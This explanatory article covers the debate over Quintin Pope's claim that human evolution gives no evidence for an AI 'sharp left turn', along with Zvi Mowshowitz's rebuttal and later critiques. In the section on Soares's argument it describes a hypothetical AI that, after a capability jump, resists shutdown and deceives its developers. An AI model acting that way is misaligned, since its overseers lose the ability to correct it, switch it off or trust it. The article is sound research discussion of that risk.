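# Zvi Mowshowitz's defense of the evolution analogy for the sharp left turn

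## The sharp left turn and Pope's case that evolution says nothing about it

The sharp left turn is a predicted event in which the capabilities of an artificial intelligence (AI) system suddenly generalize to many new domains, but its alignment, meaning its tendency to pursue what its developers intend, does not. People who expect such an event often cite human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favored ancestral humans who left more offspring. In a very short time by evolutionary standards, their descendants built an industrial civilization and invented contraception. AI researchers disagree about how much this history can tell us about AI, and some think it tells us nothing.

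The prediction in this form comes from Nate Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, posted on 15 June 2022 to LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the debate about AI risk. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, replied on 11 April 2023 that the human case gives no reason to expect a sharp left turn in AI. His essay won a prize from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization now called Coefficient Giving, which wanted arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. EA Forum's *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists $225,000 in prizes for six entries. On 29 September 2023, Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, named Pope's essay as one of two winners of a $50,000 first prize, out of 135 submissions.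 He added that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries and had sometimes liked a crisp argument for a conclusion they rejected.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) wrote that he was responding because Pope's essay had won the prize, and he called the essay's central claim false, or at least strongly overstated. According to LessWrong's *Sharp Left Turn* index page, he posted the rebuttal on 5 October 2023, six days after the prize announcement.

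A fast takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capabilities, whatever happens to alignment. In a sharp left turn, alignment also breaks down. Pope insists on this distinction in his reply to Mowshowitz. In his essay, he accepts that a fast takeoff could happen by two routes specific to AI, but he denies that the human past is a reason to expect alignment to break down when capabilities jump.

### Soares's argument

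Soares guesses that at some point a team will build an AI system that generalizes far enough beyond its training to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, and that the system will then be able to threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He thinks it will probably need no specific training for its most skilled feats, just as humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for skill at rocketry. The scenario does not depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and so gets better at redesigning itself. Soares points out that humans outstrip the other animals even though they cannot redesign their own brains.

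Soares explains why alignment would not come along with the new capabilities by comparing good reasoning to an "attractor well", a basin that many different paths lead into. Many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as the laws of arithmetic underlie countless everyday facts about sharing out apples. Training a system hard enough on almost any demanding task therefore tends to make it reason well. But good reasoning can serve any goal. The system's goal remains what Soares calls a free parameter, and he sees no comparably strong pull on it towards the goals people would choose.

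Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, notes that Soares was elaborating on a point in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay by Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that when a system holds a wrong belief, its predictions fail, and training corrects whatever produced the belief. But if the system has acquired a goal that agrees with the training objective in every training case but differs from it elsewhere, no prediction fails, so nothing in training corrects the goal.

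Soares also expects that becoming good at reasoning will damage the alignment a system already has. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running, which conflicts with letting people switch it off. He illustrates this with an imaginary company, OpenMind, whose researchers train AI systems in games and simulations to pursue objectives stated in English, to let certain characters remove them from play, and to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*. The systems also learn to answer moral questions correctly. Everything works, and the researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then a system takes the sharp left turn. Its training against wishful thinking still holds, because accurate beliefs are part of good reasoning, but its training to accept shutdown fails, and it begins to resist and, where useful, to deceive. Soares therefore gives little weight to good behavior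 before the turn. He doesn't think a language model that handles moral questions as well as it handles other questions is much evidence either way about how hard alignment is.

Soares calls human evolution the central analogy. It rests on inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in spreading its genes through its own offspring and through relatives. Selection for fitness gave apes hunger and a liking for sex, both of which served fitness in their surroundings. Apes could not have eaten or mated *because* doing so spread their genes, since they could not follow the reasoning. Humans can follow it, but gaining that ability did not change their motives. They invented condoms, and they would fight anyone who tried to take away their enjoyment of good food and make them calculate their fitness instead. He observes that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate but not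 to give up their pleasures to maximize fitness deliberately. AI safety researchers call this inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues goals that differ from its training objective.

Soares uses the same history as evidence about speed. Some people tell him that before any one AI can take control of the future, governments or other large actors will have slightly weaker systems they can use to stop it. He replies by pointing to human evolution, which he calls the one real example of intelligence being developed. Natural selection worked continuously, but once humans had machines, the records for airspeed, altitude, carrying capacity and the like rose abruptly.

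Soares expected some critics to reply that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimizer, others that humans were not so far above the evolutionary trend, and others that the invention of culture gave humans their power, so nothing that grows up inside an existing culture could gain the same advantage over us. He did not argue against these replies. He remarked that disbelieving in a hard problem is one sure way to avoid tackling it, and stated his position flatly. He conceded in passing that human developers can foresee these difficulties and adjust their training, and so have a better chance than natural selection had.

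### Pope's account of the human leap

Ten months later Pope discussed culture in detail. As Pope describes it, the argument under criticism involves an outer optimizer, which shapes a learner from outside, as natural selection shaped brains, and an inner optimizer, which is a learning or goal-seeking process that the outer one produces. Evolution built the human brain, and the brain then gained capabilities far faster than evolution could build them in. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training neural networks, adjusts a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its error. By analogy with evolution, the argument goes, SGD will create an inner optimizer somewhere inside a model, and this optimizer will learn much faster than SGD does.

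Pope uses "inner optimizer" to mean the brain's learning process, not the intelligence or values it produces. Mowshowitz sometimes uses the term for the resulting mind, which explains some of their disagreement.

Pope asks the reader to consider one generation of an ordinary animal species. The animals learn throughout their lives, and their brains together carry out many billions of steps of learning. That learning is lost when they die. The next generation inherits only a very slight genetic shift in the species' balance of traits, caused by differences in reproductive success.

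A human generation goes through the same stages with one addition: before its members die, they teach. Some fraction of their within-lifetime learning, meaning what they have picked up since birth as opposed to what their genes encode, reaches the young by cultural transmission. Pope compares this to knowledge distillation, a technique in which one neural network learns from the outputs of another. The older generation supplies the younger with better training data than it could have found alone. (Other animals do pass some things on without genes. Pope later answered that their channels are already roughly full, so each generation gets a fixed head start and nothing builds up.)

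The addition matters so much, on his account, because brains learn far faster than species evolve. Pope offers a deliberately cautious estimate. Let a brain make two updates a second, an update being one small adjustment in response to experience, and let a generation last only 20 years:

2 updates per second × about 630 million seconds in 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

In the same 20 years evolution makes a single update, the slight shift in the mix of genes. Now suppose that nearly all of what a generation learns is lost, and that only one part in 10,000 enters the lasting stock of human culture:

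1.2 billion × 1/10,000 ≈ 120,000

Pope rounds this down, and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

The calculation counts updates, but the conclusion is about information, so the argument has to assume that a single update in one brain gathers at least as much information as a whole generation of natural selection. Pope thinks it probably gathers more, because the brain is probably the stronger optimizer. If a brain update gathered only a thousandth as much as a generation of selection, the factor of 100,000 would shrink to about 100.

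Pope holds that individual ancestral humans became more capable gradually, as their brains grew larger or more efficient. For a long time this made little difference because each generation's learning was lost. Once culture let learning accumulate, the existing capacity made a large difference. This is usually called an overhang, a large unused resource that produces a sudden jump once something makes it usable.

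Pope compares evolution to a badly designed training program with two levels. The outer level starts a learner from scratch, lets it take billions of steps, takes one step of its own, deletes the learner, and repeats. Pope argues that such a program is bound to show a sudden leap as soon as learners find a way to pass their results to their successors. In his view, the leap is sudden only because the program had been throwing away what each learner had learned, so it gives no reason to think that inner learners generally tend to leap.

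Pope later clarified that he considers the overhang necessary for civilization, but not sufficient. A species may also need a favorable environment, a habit of paying close attention to its own kind, or a life not spent entirely in water. But if the leap to civilization required a vast unused resource, a process without one will not repeat it.

### Why AI training is supposed to be different

Pope argues that AI developers do not train models the way evolution trained brains. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, guided by scaling laws, which are measured regularities in how performance improves with model size and data. The evolutionary approach would be to divide that power among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs and keep only a little statistical information about which designs did well. What a model learns in one step of SGD also carries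 over to the next. Pope therefore says that AI has already had its sharp left turn, because the field long ago stopped wasting effort in the way that left evolution with so much to gain.

Pope himself raises the objection that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which looks much like deleting the learner. He replies that each leading model uses a multiple of the computing power of the one before. If the multiple were ten, all the earlier models together would have used only about a ninth as much as the newest. Recovering all of that work would help somewhat, but the gain would be far smaller than the billionfold disparity between a brain's updates and evolution's.

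### The conditional, the parable and the three conditions

Pope draws a general rule from this comparison and marks it as extremely important. If we understand the mechanism behind humanity's sharp left turn, and that mechanism does not apply to AI development, then there is no reason to refer to evolution when forecasting how fast AI will develop, even as an illustrative example. Mowshowitz's main objection is to this step.

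Pope supports the rule with a parable. Engineers are trying to build very reliable cars, and so far none of their prototypes can carry as much as one strong human. Someone warns that the cars will tend to burst into flames once they become powerful enough. No prototype has done so, but cars from an earlier manufacturer, EVO-Inc., sometimes exploded. The engineers investigate and discover that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc., and that its cars explode because the clowns fitted them with armed landmines in place of hubcaps.

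Pope says other car makers can learn almost nothing from this, because the remedy is to leave the landmines off. He specifies that the clowns were neither greedy executives who cut corners nor optimists who underestimated a hard engineering problem, since ordinary companies might well share those faults. He adds that a false lesson can do harm. Real cars have fuel tanks that may catch fire in a crash. An engineer who studied EVO-Inc.'s crash data might conclude that the danger was flying shrapnel and put armor between the driver and the wheels, which would do nothing about the fuel tank.

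Evolution is EVO-Inc., and Pope spells out what the landmines correspond to. To get a sharp left turn by the mechanism that produced the human one, an AI developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create a very obvious inner optimizer whose own training objective makes no mention of human values or objectives. The brain is the model for this. It learns from prediction errors and from its reward circuitry, and neither of them refers to genetic fitness.
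2. Give that inner optimizer billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer has. A developer who suspects that this has happened by accident, Pope suggests, should look for a part of the system that updates its parameters about a billion times as often as the explicit training process does.
3. Let the inner optimizer run with no supervision, limits or intervention from the outer one. Evolution does not step in during a person's life when that person is failing to learn behavior that would promote fitness.

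Pope thinks the same two-level arrangement predictably produced the near-total gap between human values and genetic fitness, because he sees ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs. He therefore means the three conditions to explain evolution's alignment failure as well as its leap in capabilities.

Pope thinks nobody would do these things, and only partly because of safety concerns. He thinks the second condition would be a terrible use of computing power even for a developer who cared only about capabilities. He cites two pieces of evidence from machine learning. One is Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, in which an outer training loop prepares a network to learn new tasks quickly in an inner loop. This method used 10 to 40 times more computing power on the inner loop than on the outer. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's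 computation or, in one variant, the whole loop.

The other is GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when Pope was writing. OpenAI reported that extensive tuning was not feasible for a training run of that size, and that it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from smaller models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power. Pope doubts that all of the tuning behind GPT-4 used even as much computing power as the final run. If he is right, recovering all of it would have less than doubled the computing power available for that run.

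## Mowshowitz's reply and what counts as evidence

Mowshowitz notes that people usually cite a historical precedent to support their own view, whereas Pope argues that the evolutionary precedent supports nobody's. Pope bases this on his rule about when to leave evolution out of forecasts. Mowshowitz objects that being able to explain one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether.

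He adds that the same standard would eliminate most arguments from reference classes, the groups of past cases that forecasters use to judge a new one. For example, a forecaster might predict that a new railway will run over budget because earlier ones did. The forecaster can often explain each earlier overrun, but the explanations rarely fit the new project exactly. Mowshowitz has not seen Pope or other skeptics apply such a strict test elsewhere, and he doesn't think doing so would make sense.

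Part of this objection does not apply to what Pope wrote. Pope's rule has two conditions, and Mowshowitz's first summary leaves out the second, that the mechanism does not operate in AI development. Pope was also writing only about forecasts of how fast AI will develop, though his closing phrase, "not for anything", makes it easy to read him as talking about every use of evolution.

One commenter on Mowshowitz's post defended the rule by comparing evolution with voting. Natural selection does not normally select for groups, for reasons biologists understand, but first-past-the-post elections have parties built into them. Anyone who knows both facts should not use evolution to predict whether elections will favor groups. The example works because we know exactly which feature of evolution is missing from elections. Mowshowitz does not fully accept Pope's account of the human leap, so the AI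 case is less clear to him.

### The three conditions and the exploding cars

Mowshowitz thinks that Pope's three conditions for repeating the human leap all ask for more than the danger requires.

Mowshowitz sees no reason to require that a developer create the inner optimizer "deliberately", because it would have the same effects if it arose by accident. GPT-4 presumably simulates goal-seeking people to predict what they will write, and he asks whether its developers created those optimizers deliberately. He later added that evolution does nothing deliberately, so the requirement makes the comparison with evolution less exact. He also thinks it very unlikely that human values in general will ever be the exact target of an optimizer, even if somebody learns how to specify them. An objective that omits them, as Pope's first condition requires, would then be normal rather than an unusual mistake.

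Mowshowitz considers the billionfold advantage in optimization power arbitrary, because an inner optimizer should only need to be better than the outer one at the relevant tasks. A commenter who took Pope's side agreed that the exact threshold matters little, provided the gap is too large for SGD to correct the inner optimizer in time. The same commenter defended the word "deliberately" because developers can choose how many supervisory steps to take for each step the model takes, and can look for any component that updates suspiciously fast. That is a reason to think developers could catch an accidental inner optimizer, but it could still do harm if they fail to look.

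Mowshowitz's most substantive objection is to the third condition, that the inner optimizer must run unsupervised. He points out that natural selection does supervise human culture, because groups whose customs leave them with few children tend to stay small, as monastic forms of Christianity did. Selection has always shaped culture this way and has still failed to align it with genetic fitness. It did better when culture changed slowly. Now that culture changes quickly compared with a human lifetime, he sees far more people in cultures that are very bad at reproduction.

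Pope's third condition was narrower, since it concerned only intervention during a person's life. Selection acts afterwards, through the number of descendants. Mowshowitz's example is compatible with Pope's condition, but it suggests that supervision can exist and still fail once the learner outpaces the supervisor. A developer who checked a fast-learning system too rarely would face a similar problem.

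Pope replied in the comments that Mowshowitz had misunderstood the purpose of the list of conditions. It covers only a sharp left turn that happens for the same mechanistic reasons as the human one. Pope never claimed that these are the only conditions under which an AI could take a sharp left turn, let alone become misaligned. This answers the charge that he was making a sweeping claim about alignment, but he did not address the example of culture. Mowshowitz accepted that he had lost sight of the distinction when he wrote his post, but he still could not see why the comparison with evolution should depend on a billionfold gap or on anyone's intentions.

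They also disagree about Pope's parable of EVO-Inc., a car maker that fits armed landmines in place of hubcaps. Pope put insane space clowns in charge of the company so that it would share no causes with human car makers. Mowshowitz argues that if major corporations fitted landmines, and had also won most of the market and built the world's most functional cars until recently, we would learn something about how far to trust corporations, or people in general, to notice obvious dangers. Pope replies that this assumes shared causes. Mowshowitz answers that even an example designed to have none turns out to have some. The parable can't settle the dispute, which is about whether evolution resembles the clowns or a careless corporation.

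### The slow world

Mowshowitz says that even if he accepted all of Pope's individual arguments, Pope's conclusion would not follow, because evidence does not work that way. He asks the reader to imagine that civilization had taken millions of years to reach its present state, with steady gains in capability, and that people consciously pursued genetic fitness most of the time. Anyone who saw that history would surely be more optimistic about AI, so the history we actually see must be a reason for less optimism.

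Soares believes that sharp left turns have general causes in how optimization works, which produced the human leap and will produce another in AI. As Pope reads him, the human leap was almost certain if such causes exist and almost impossible if they don't, which would make the leap very strong evidence for them. Pope answers that the leap was almost certain either way, because evolution's wasteful two-level arrangement was enough to cause it.

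Bayes' theorem shows how much depends on this. Write G for the existence of general causes:

P(G, given the leap) = P(G) × P(leap if G) ÷ [P(G) × P(leap if G) + P(not G) × P(leap if not G)]

Neither man names a starting probability. Suppose it is 50% and that general causes would have made the leap certain. How much the leap should raise that probability then depends only on how likely the leap was without them.

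| Chance of the leap without general causes | Chance of no leap without them | Probability of general causes after seeing the leap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 53% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% |

The leap carries no information only in the last row, where a world without a leap cannot happen. Pope therefore has to say that Mowshowitz's slow world was nearly impossible. If it had a real chance of occurring, observing it would have counted against general causes, so its absence must count in their favor. One of Pope's defenders in the comments overlooked this. He said that a slow history would greatly strengthen the optimists' case, but that the actual history does nothing for the pessimists. Both statements can be roughly true only if a slow history was very unlikely.

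Pope himself is consistent. He calls the slow world close to impossible and says it would break nearly all his models of how optimizing processes gain capabilities. His expectations for AI would then depend on whatever models replaced them.

Pope doesn't need the slow world to have been impossible, either. If it had a 10% chance, the leap raises the probability of general causes only from 50% to 53%, so "no evidence" would be strictly false but hardly misleading. If it had a 50% chance, the probability rises to 67%, and his title would be seriously wrong.

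Mowshowitz's figure may be too close to 1. He bases it on the overhang, but the overhang's effect depends on how much of each generation's learning survived, and the estimate in Pope's essay, one part in 10,000, was a cautious guess. If only one part in 100 million had survived, the same arithmetic would make culture about 12 times faster than biological evolution, and progress would have been much more gradual. Hominids were making stone tools about 2.5 million years ago but did not farm until about 12,000 years ago, so some skill can evidently pass between generations for a very long time without an explosion.

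In Pope's favor, a culture that loses so much may never produce a civilization, in which case the slow world would still be rare. Pope's concession that a species may also need a favorable environment doesn't weaken his argument. Such requirements make civilization less likely whether or not general causes exist, and the result depends only on the ratio between the two likelihoods. His argument makes a sudden leap the more probable outcome but doesn't establish that it was nearly certain.

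Mowshowitz does not find the slow world so strange. He says he could write a novel about a society that had long honored people for maximizing their genetic fitness, and that this custom might help explain why its civilization and intelligence developed slowly. He admits that for the full effect, its people would also have to be much more reluctant than real humans to change their behavior in new circumstances. Another commenter objects that being able to write the novel proves nothing, because an impossible world would have inconsistencies that the author would have to hide.

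Mowshowitz also suggests that Pope may have already accepted the evidence from evolution through other sources, and so may be puzzled that people keep citing it. That would seriously undermine the calculation. If Pope's models of optimization already reflect what happened to humans, the leap will look inevitable to him even if the evidence had weight, because he has already counted it.

### Shared causes with different effects

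Pope says that when he explains his objection in person, people often try to rescue the analogy by changing it, for example by comparing evolution to AI programmers instead of SGD. He thinks this fails too, because programmers' reasons for choosing a training method are nothing like the considerations that led evolution to "choose" the brain. In a comment on the EA Forum, Pope called drawing inferences about machine learning from evolution only slightly less absurd than drawing inferences about cheesy humor from dairy products. He limited this claim to most of the outcomes that matter for alignment.

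Pope grants that evolution and AI development share some causes, if only the laws of physics. He recommends drawing a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects, for evolution and another for AI. What happened in evolution may change our estimate of a cause in the first graph, and if that cause is also in the second, the new estimate applies there too. But a shared cause can produce a sudden leap in one graph without producing one in the other. If a set of assumptions that predicts no sudden leap in AI already predicts the human leap when we apply it to evolution, then learning about the human leap gives us no reason to revise those assumptions.

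His first example is the principle that a more powerful optimizer, running for more steps, makes more progress. For AI, this predicts that performance will go on improving with scale, as it has so far. For evolution, the principle combines with the arrival of culture, which suddenly put to use about a billion times more optimization power, and so predicts an extremely sharp acceleration. (The billion corresponds to the number of updates that a brain makes in a generation, not to his estimate of how much faster culture advanced.)

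The second example is the hypothesis that reinforcement learning systems, which learn from rewards, simply do what they are trained to do. Pope considers this false, but closer to the truth than most LessWrong readers think. The hypothesis would be fairly reassuring about AI, but it also predicts that modern humans will behave very differently from their ancestors, because each generation learns afresh from different experiences.

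Mowshowitz disputes the reassuring half of the second example. He more or less believes the hypothesis by his own definitions, but he doesn't consider sharp left turns weird. He expects any system with the necessary capabilities to behave that way, as a human would in the same position. Pope's examples do show that a harmless picture of AI can be consistent with the human leap, but they don't show that the picture is correct, and Mowshowitz doesn't concede that it is.

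Pope and Mowshowitz agree that most pairs of observations give no evidence about each other. Pope's example is that the dust specks on his pillow are no guide to North Korea's nuclear program. Mowshowitz doubts that evolution and AI are that unrelated. He objected that Pope treated a difference between two causal graphs as grounds for dismissing an inference. Useful precedents nearly always differ somewhere in their causes, and he thinks such differences should usually weaken the inference without cancelling it.

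When Pope carries out the exercise himself, the lessons that transfer from evolution are trivial or obvious: more optimization power brings faster progress, human-level general intelligence is possible, developers should not spend most of their computing power searching over network designs, and retraining a fresh copy of a system on different data will change how it behaves. Mowshowitz accepts all of these but says they are not what he takes from the analogy.

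Mowshowitz also accuses Pope of a double standard, since Pope often cites parallels between humans and AIs when they give reason for optimism. Pope replies that analogies should be judged by causal structure rather than overall resemblance. A brain learning during its lifetime and a neural network in training differ in many ways, but their shared causes play similar roles, so he thinks one can draw informative conclusions from the comparison. For example, brains learn without stochastic gradient descent, so other learning rules must be able to compete with it, at least on brainlike architectures. Brains also need far less data than GPT-4 did, so more data-efficient architectures must exist. Mowshowitz agrees with most of this and urges Pope to consider what the same logic would imply in other cases.

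### Two meanings of "sharp left turn"

Some of the disagreement is about what "sharp left turn" means. In his post, Mowshowitz describes AI systems taking over AI research and reaching vast superintelligence within years, and comments, "That seems like a sharp enough left turn to me." Pope objects that this is only a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz explains that he meant such a takeoff would be enough to break alignment. He expects any sufficiently large advance in capabilities to defeat all known alignment techniques.

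Mowshowitz also uses the term more broadly than Pope, who has in mind one event in human history. Mowshowitz thinks that people constantly take small sharp left turns, both as individuals and as groups. In his view, people change how they behave when they are in a situation far from anything they learned in, have a new option, and know they can use it. He acknowledges that this may not be the standard meaning.

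The broader meaning affects the calculation because a billionfold overhang, which might make the one great leap nearly certain, doesn't obviously explain why individuals drop old behavior when a new opportunity appears. If people do this regularly, the human record contains many pieces of evidence, and Pope's likelihood of 1 applies only to the great leap. Mowshowitz uses the broader meaning to describe a more modest alternative history, in which the leap came later and more gradually and people held to their earlier behavior better in unfamiliar conditions. That world is harder to call impossible than the original slow world, but it would also do less to discredit general causes, so its absence is weaker evidence for them. Mowshowitz gives no worked examples of these small turns in the exchange, and the more ordinary they are, the less they resemble the single catastrophic failure that Soares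 predicts.

By the end of the exchange, Mowshowitz had conceded two substantive points. He accepted that he had read Pope's rule more strongly than Pope intended, though he remained unsure how else he could have read it. He also agreed that if the human leap would have happened almost regardless of the details, it is no reason to expect another in AI. In that case, people should argue about the mechanisms that made the leap inevitable and what those mechanisms imply. He thinks people cite evolution because most of them would not find the mechanisms obvious without seeing the result first.

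Mowshowitz thinks the leap was only somewhat overdetermined. If humans had missed this leap but had still become more intelligent, he thinks they would have made a somewhat different one later. This brings him closer to Pope on how likely a leap was, but not necessarily on what caused it. If a leap could have happened in several ways, the explanation may be more general than Pope's overhang.

Mowshowitz left the mechanisms largely undeveloped, saying that his and Pope's causal models were too much to unpack in a comment. Byrnes left the post out of his 2025 review of the debate for a similar reason. He found that it mostly answered very specific points and made few new positive arguments. Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution differs too much from the likely training of advanced AI for us to draw many detailed lessons from it. But he is happy to use evolution as an existence proof, or to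 illustrate true claims about learning algorithms in general, which is more than Pope's rule allows.

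## Whether the human leap was a one-off and whether AI training has an equivalent

Pope's explanation of the human leap depends on the claim that almost everything other animals learn dies with them. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, considers this somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals have many ways of passing on information without genes. Parents teach, the young imitate them, mothers pass on useful microbes and chemical signals, and beavers leave their dams behind. Kulveit argues that passing on what one has learned is so obviously useful that ways of doing it keep evolving, so it would be surprising if an enormous gain of this kind had gone unused.

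Kulveit's main example is mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey perform it. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey cortex do this, which he takes to mean that monkeys are well able to copy their parents. If poor transmission from parent to offspring had been the only obstacle to civilization, he says, every species that learns a lot from its parents should have built one.

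Kulveit suggests that culture may have been a new search process. Ideas and practices spread from brain to brain, and once a typical practice produced more than one copy of itself, a second kind of evolution began. It ran on many brains at once, outlasted each of them, and was much faster than genetic evolution. It found fire, symbolic language and trade.

To show why the difference matters, he imagines a world where any human ancestor who exactly repeats a particular string of 128 bits can cast a spell that raises fitness by 50%. The string holds about as much information as 16 typed characters, so any ape that can copy its parents' movements could pass it on. But there are about 3 × 10^38 possible strings and nobody knows the right one, so nothing happens for ages until someone stumbles on it. In that world, measuring how much each generation passes on would give no warning of the leap.

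Kulveit thinks we know too little to rule this out, though he doesn't claim it happened. The first condition of Pope's rule, that we understand the mechanism, is therefore not met. Studying living humans doesn't help much either, because culture has been shaping human genes for some ten thousand generations. He compares this to chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves, but not because their ancestors had an overhang of loyalty and harmlessness. He does not conclude that evolution is strong evidence for a sharp left turn.

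Jacob Cannell, another critic of the sharp left turn, answered that none of Kulveit's animal channels can carry much general knowledge about the world without symbolic language. In Cannell's view, civilization begins when a species passes on enough new knowledge to outweigh what it loses through death. A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose that each generation discovers an amount *g* of knowledge and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The total then settles at

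g ÷ (1 − r)

If half of each generation's knowledge survives to the next, knowledge levels off at twice what one generation could discover alone. It levels off at 10 times that amount if 90% survives, and at 100 times if 99% does. If nothing is lost, knowledge grows forever. Gradual improvements in transmission could therefore lead to a sudden leap without any lucky discovery.

Kulveit replied that Cannell's claim about language was probably untrue, and that it would support Kulveit's own view if it were true. He thinks symbolic language is more like a piece of code than a quantity of data, and is the sort of invention that can arrive abruptly. Cannell's version is more reassuring about AI, since language models learn from human text from the start and have already passed his threshold.

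### What animals can pass on

Two experiments from March 2024 are relevant to this dispute. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a puzzle box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for 36 to 72 hours in total, and no bee opened one. The experimenters then trained some bees as demonstrators, which took about two days per bee and required a temporary reward for pushing the blue tab. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned to open the box, although none ever received a reward for the first step.

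In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get food from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, insert the ball, and push the drawer back in. None managed this in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 other chimpanzees learned the skill, each after watching others do it at least nine times.

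These results count against the original wording of Pope's essay, which said genes were an animal's only way to pass on information. Even a bumblebee can learn from another bee a skill that no bee in the experiment discovered alone. But in both experiments humans had to supply the skill, and a species that copies well still needs useful skills to copy.

Some animal cultures also build up over time. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*, a 2025 review, gives the example of bighorn sheep that people moved into areas where earlier populations had died out. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations they migrated further and became better at reaching fresh grazing.

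Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, think human culture is unusual because it has no apparent limit. They conclude that accumulation and accurate copying also occur in other animals. Morgan explains in ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) that animal cultures accumulate changes until they run into constraints and stop. He suggests that other animals may be unable to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals, as people do even when cooking breakfast.

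This supports Pope's later answer that animal channels are already full, but it suggests a different cause for the leap. If animals were limited by what they could think, the leap required a change in individual minds, whereas Pope says that individual brains improved smoothly and that culture made the difference. One commenter on his essay thought that meerkats that inherited everything their ancestors had learned would probably still live like ordinary meerkats and be perhaps 30% better at it. Morgan and Feldman offer their cognitive explanation only as a hypothesis, so the cause remains open, as Kulveit says.

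The archaeological record fits a slow approach to a threshold. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, assessed what kinds of teaching people would have needed to pass on 103 Paleolithic cultural traits. They conclude that our ancestors could explain things to each other at least 600,000 years ago, and they see a tipping point for modern language between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. This looks more like Cannell's account than like Kulveit's spell. But these conclusions depend on modern researchers' judgments of how hard ancient skills were to learn.

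There may also have been more than one leap. A commenter on the EA Forum counts at least two, one when early modern humans pulled ahead of other hominins and another, much later, when farming societies pulled ahead of other humans. The commenter thinks Pope explains only the first, since the first farmers' ancestors had had culture for a very long time. Farming arose independently in about six places, so a single lucky discovery can't explain it. Pope could reply that settled life and writing helped more knowledge survive, like moving from 90% to 99% in the simple model. If so, large accelerations can happen long after the original bottleneck has gone, which makes the absence of that bottleneck in AI less reassuring.

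### Two routes to a fast takeoff

Pope describes two ways AI capabilities could still rise very quickly. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would speed up sharply around the time they contributed more than humans. Or AIs could seek out new training data. A system trying to improve at bioengineering, for example, might gather and analyze biological data much faster than human scientists can.

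He expects both routes to produce a smaller jump than culture did, because neither would suddenly introduce an optimizer many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. In the comments, he said that a repeat of the human mechanism would require usable optimization power to jump by five to nine orders of magnitude. He also expects the gains to be less general. He thinks humans became capable in so many fields because science kept giving them more to learn from, so he expects an AI to have difficulty mastering a new field without data from it. He also thinks developers can study both routes by experimenting on existing systems.

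In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Mowshowitz argues that using AIs to do AI research and using them to gather training data both closely resemble culture. The first is like people working out how to train other people, and the second is like people preparing lessons for their children. He asks why development would not speed up by orders of magnitude once an AI could do a human researcher's job at machine speed and in many copies. Even if automation arrives one task at a time, he doesn't think that would slow the takeoff enough to matter compared with how long earlier stages of history lasted.

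| Stage | Approximate length, according to Mowshowitz |
|---|---|
| The universe | Tens of billions of years |
| Life and Earth | Billions |
| Land animals | Hundreds of millions |
| Primates | Tens of millions |
| Human-style primates | Millions |
| *Homo sapiens* | Hundreds of thousands |
| Cultural transmission | Tens of thousands |
| Agricultural civilization | Thousands |
| Industrial civilization | Hundreds |
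| Information age | Decades |
| AI takeoff to vast superintelligence | Years at most |

Each stage is roughly a tenth as long as the one before. This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of these stages contain the later ones and so had to be longer. Anyone who picks milestones that get closer together towards the present will get a similar list. If Colagè and d'Errico are right, cultural transmission is also much older than the table indicates.

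The table shows that Pope and Mowshowitz measure abruptness differently. Pope looks at how much faster the new process is than the old one, while Mowshowitz looks at how much time people would have to react. A tenfold acceleration is tiny compared with the factor of 100,000 that Pope estimates for culture, but it could still shorten decades to years.

Mowshowitz also rejects the prediction that gains will be less general. Humans kept gaining abilities, getting stuck for lack of others, and using new abilities to get past the obstacle. He sees no reason why AIs would not do the same. He adds that if human generality came from accumulated tools and teaching, that is a reason to expect AIs to become more general. One commenter on Pope's essay suggested that this could happen without new data if an AI, past a certain level of understanding, suddenly got much more out of everything it had already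 read. Nobody in the exchange offers evidence that such a level exists.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Byrnes thinks Pope's account of culture is incomplete because it mainly discusses the transmission of ideas. He argues that progress also requires people to generate ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them without limit. Pope expects no comparable jump from AI because humans pass on far more than other animals, and language models also take in a great deal of human knowledge. Byrnes thinks a model that absorbs what people know is already important, but one that could also judge new ideas and build on them might go arbitrarily far beyond human knowledge.

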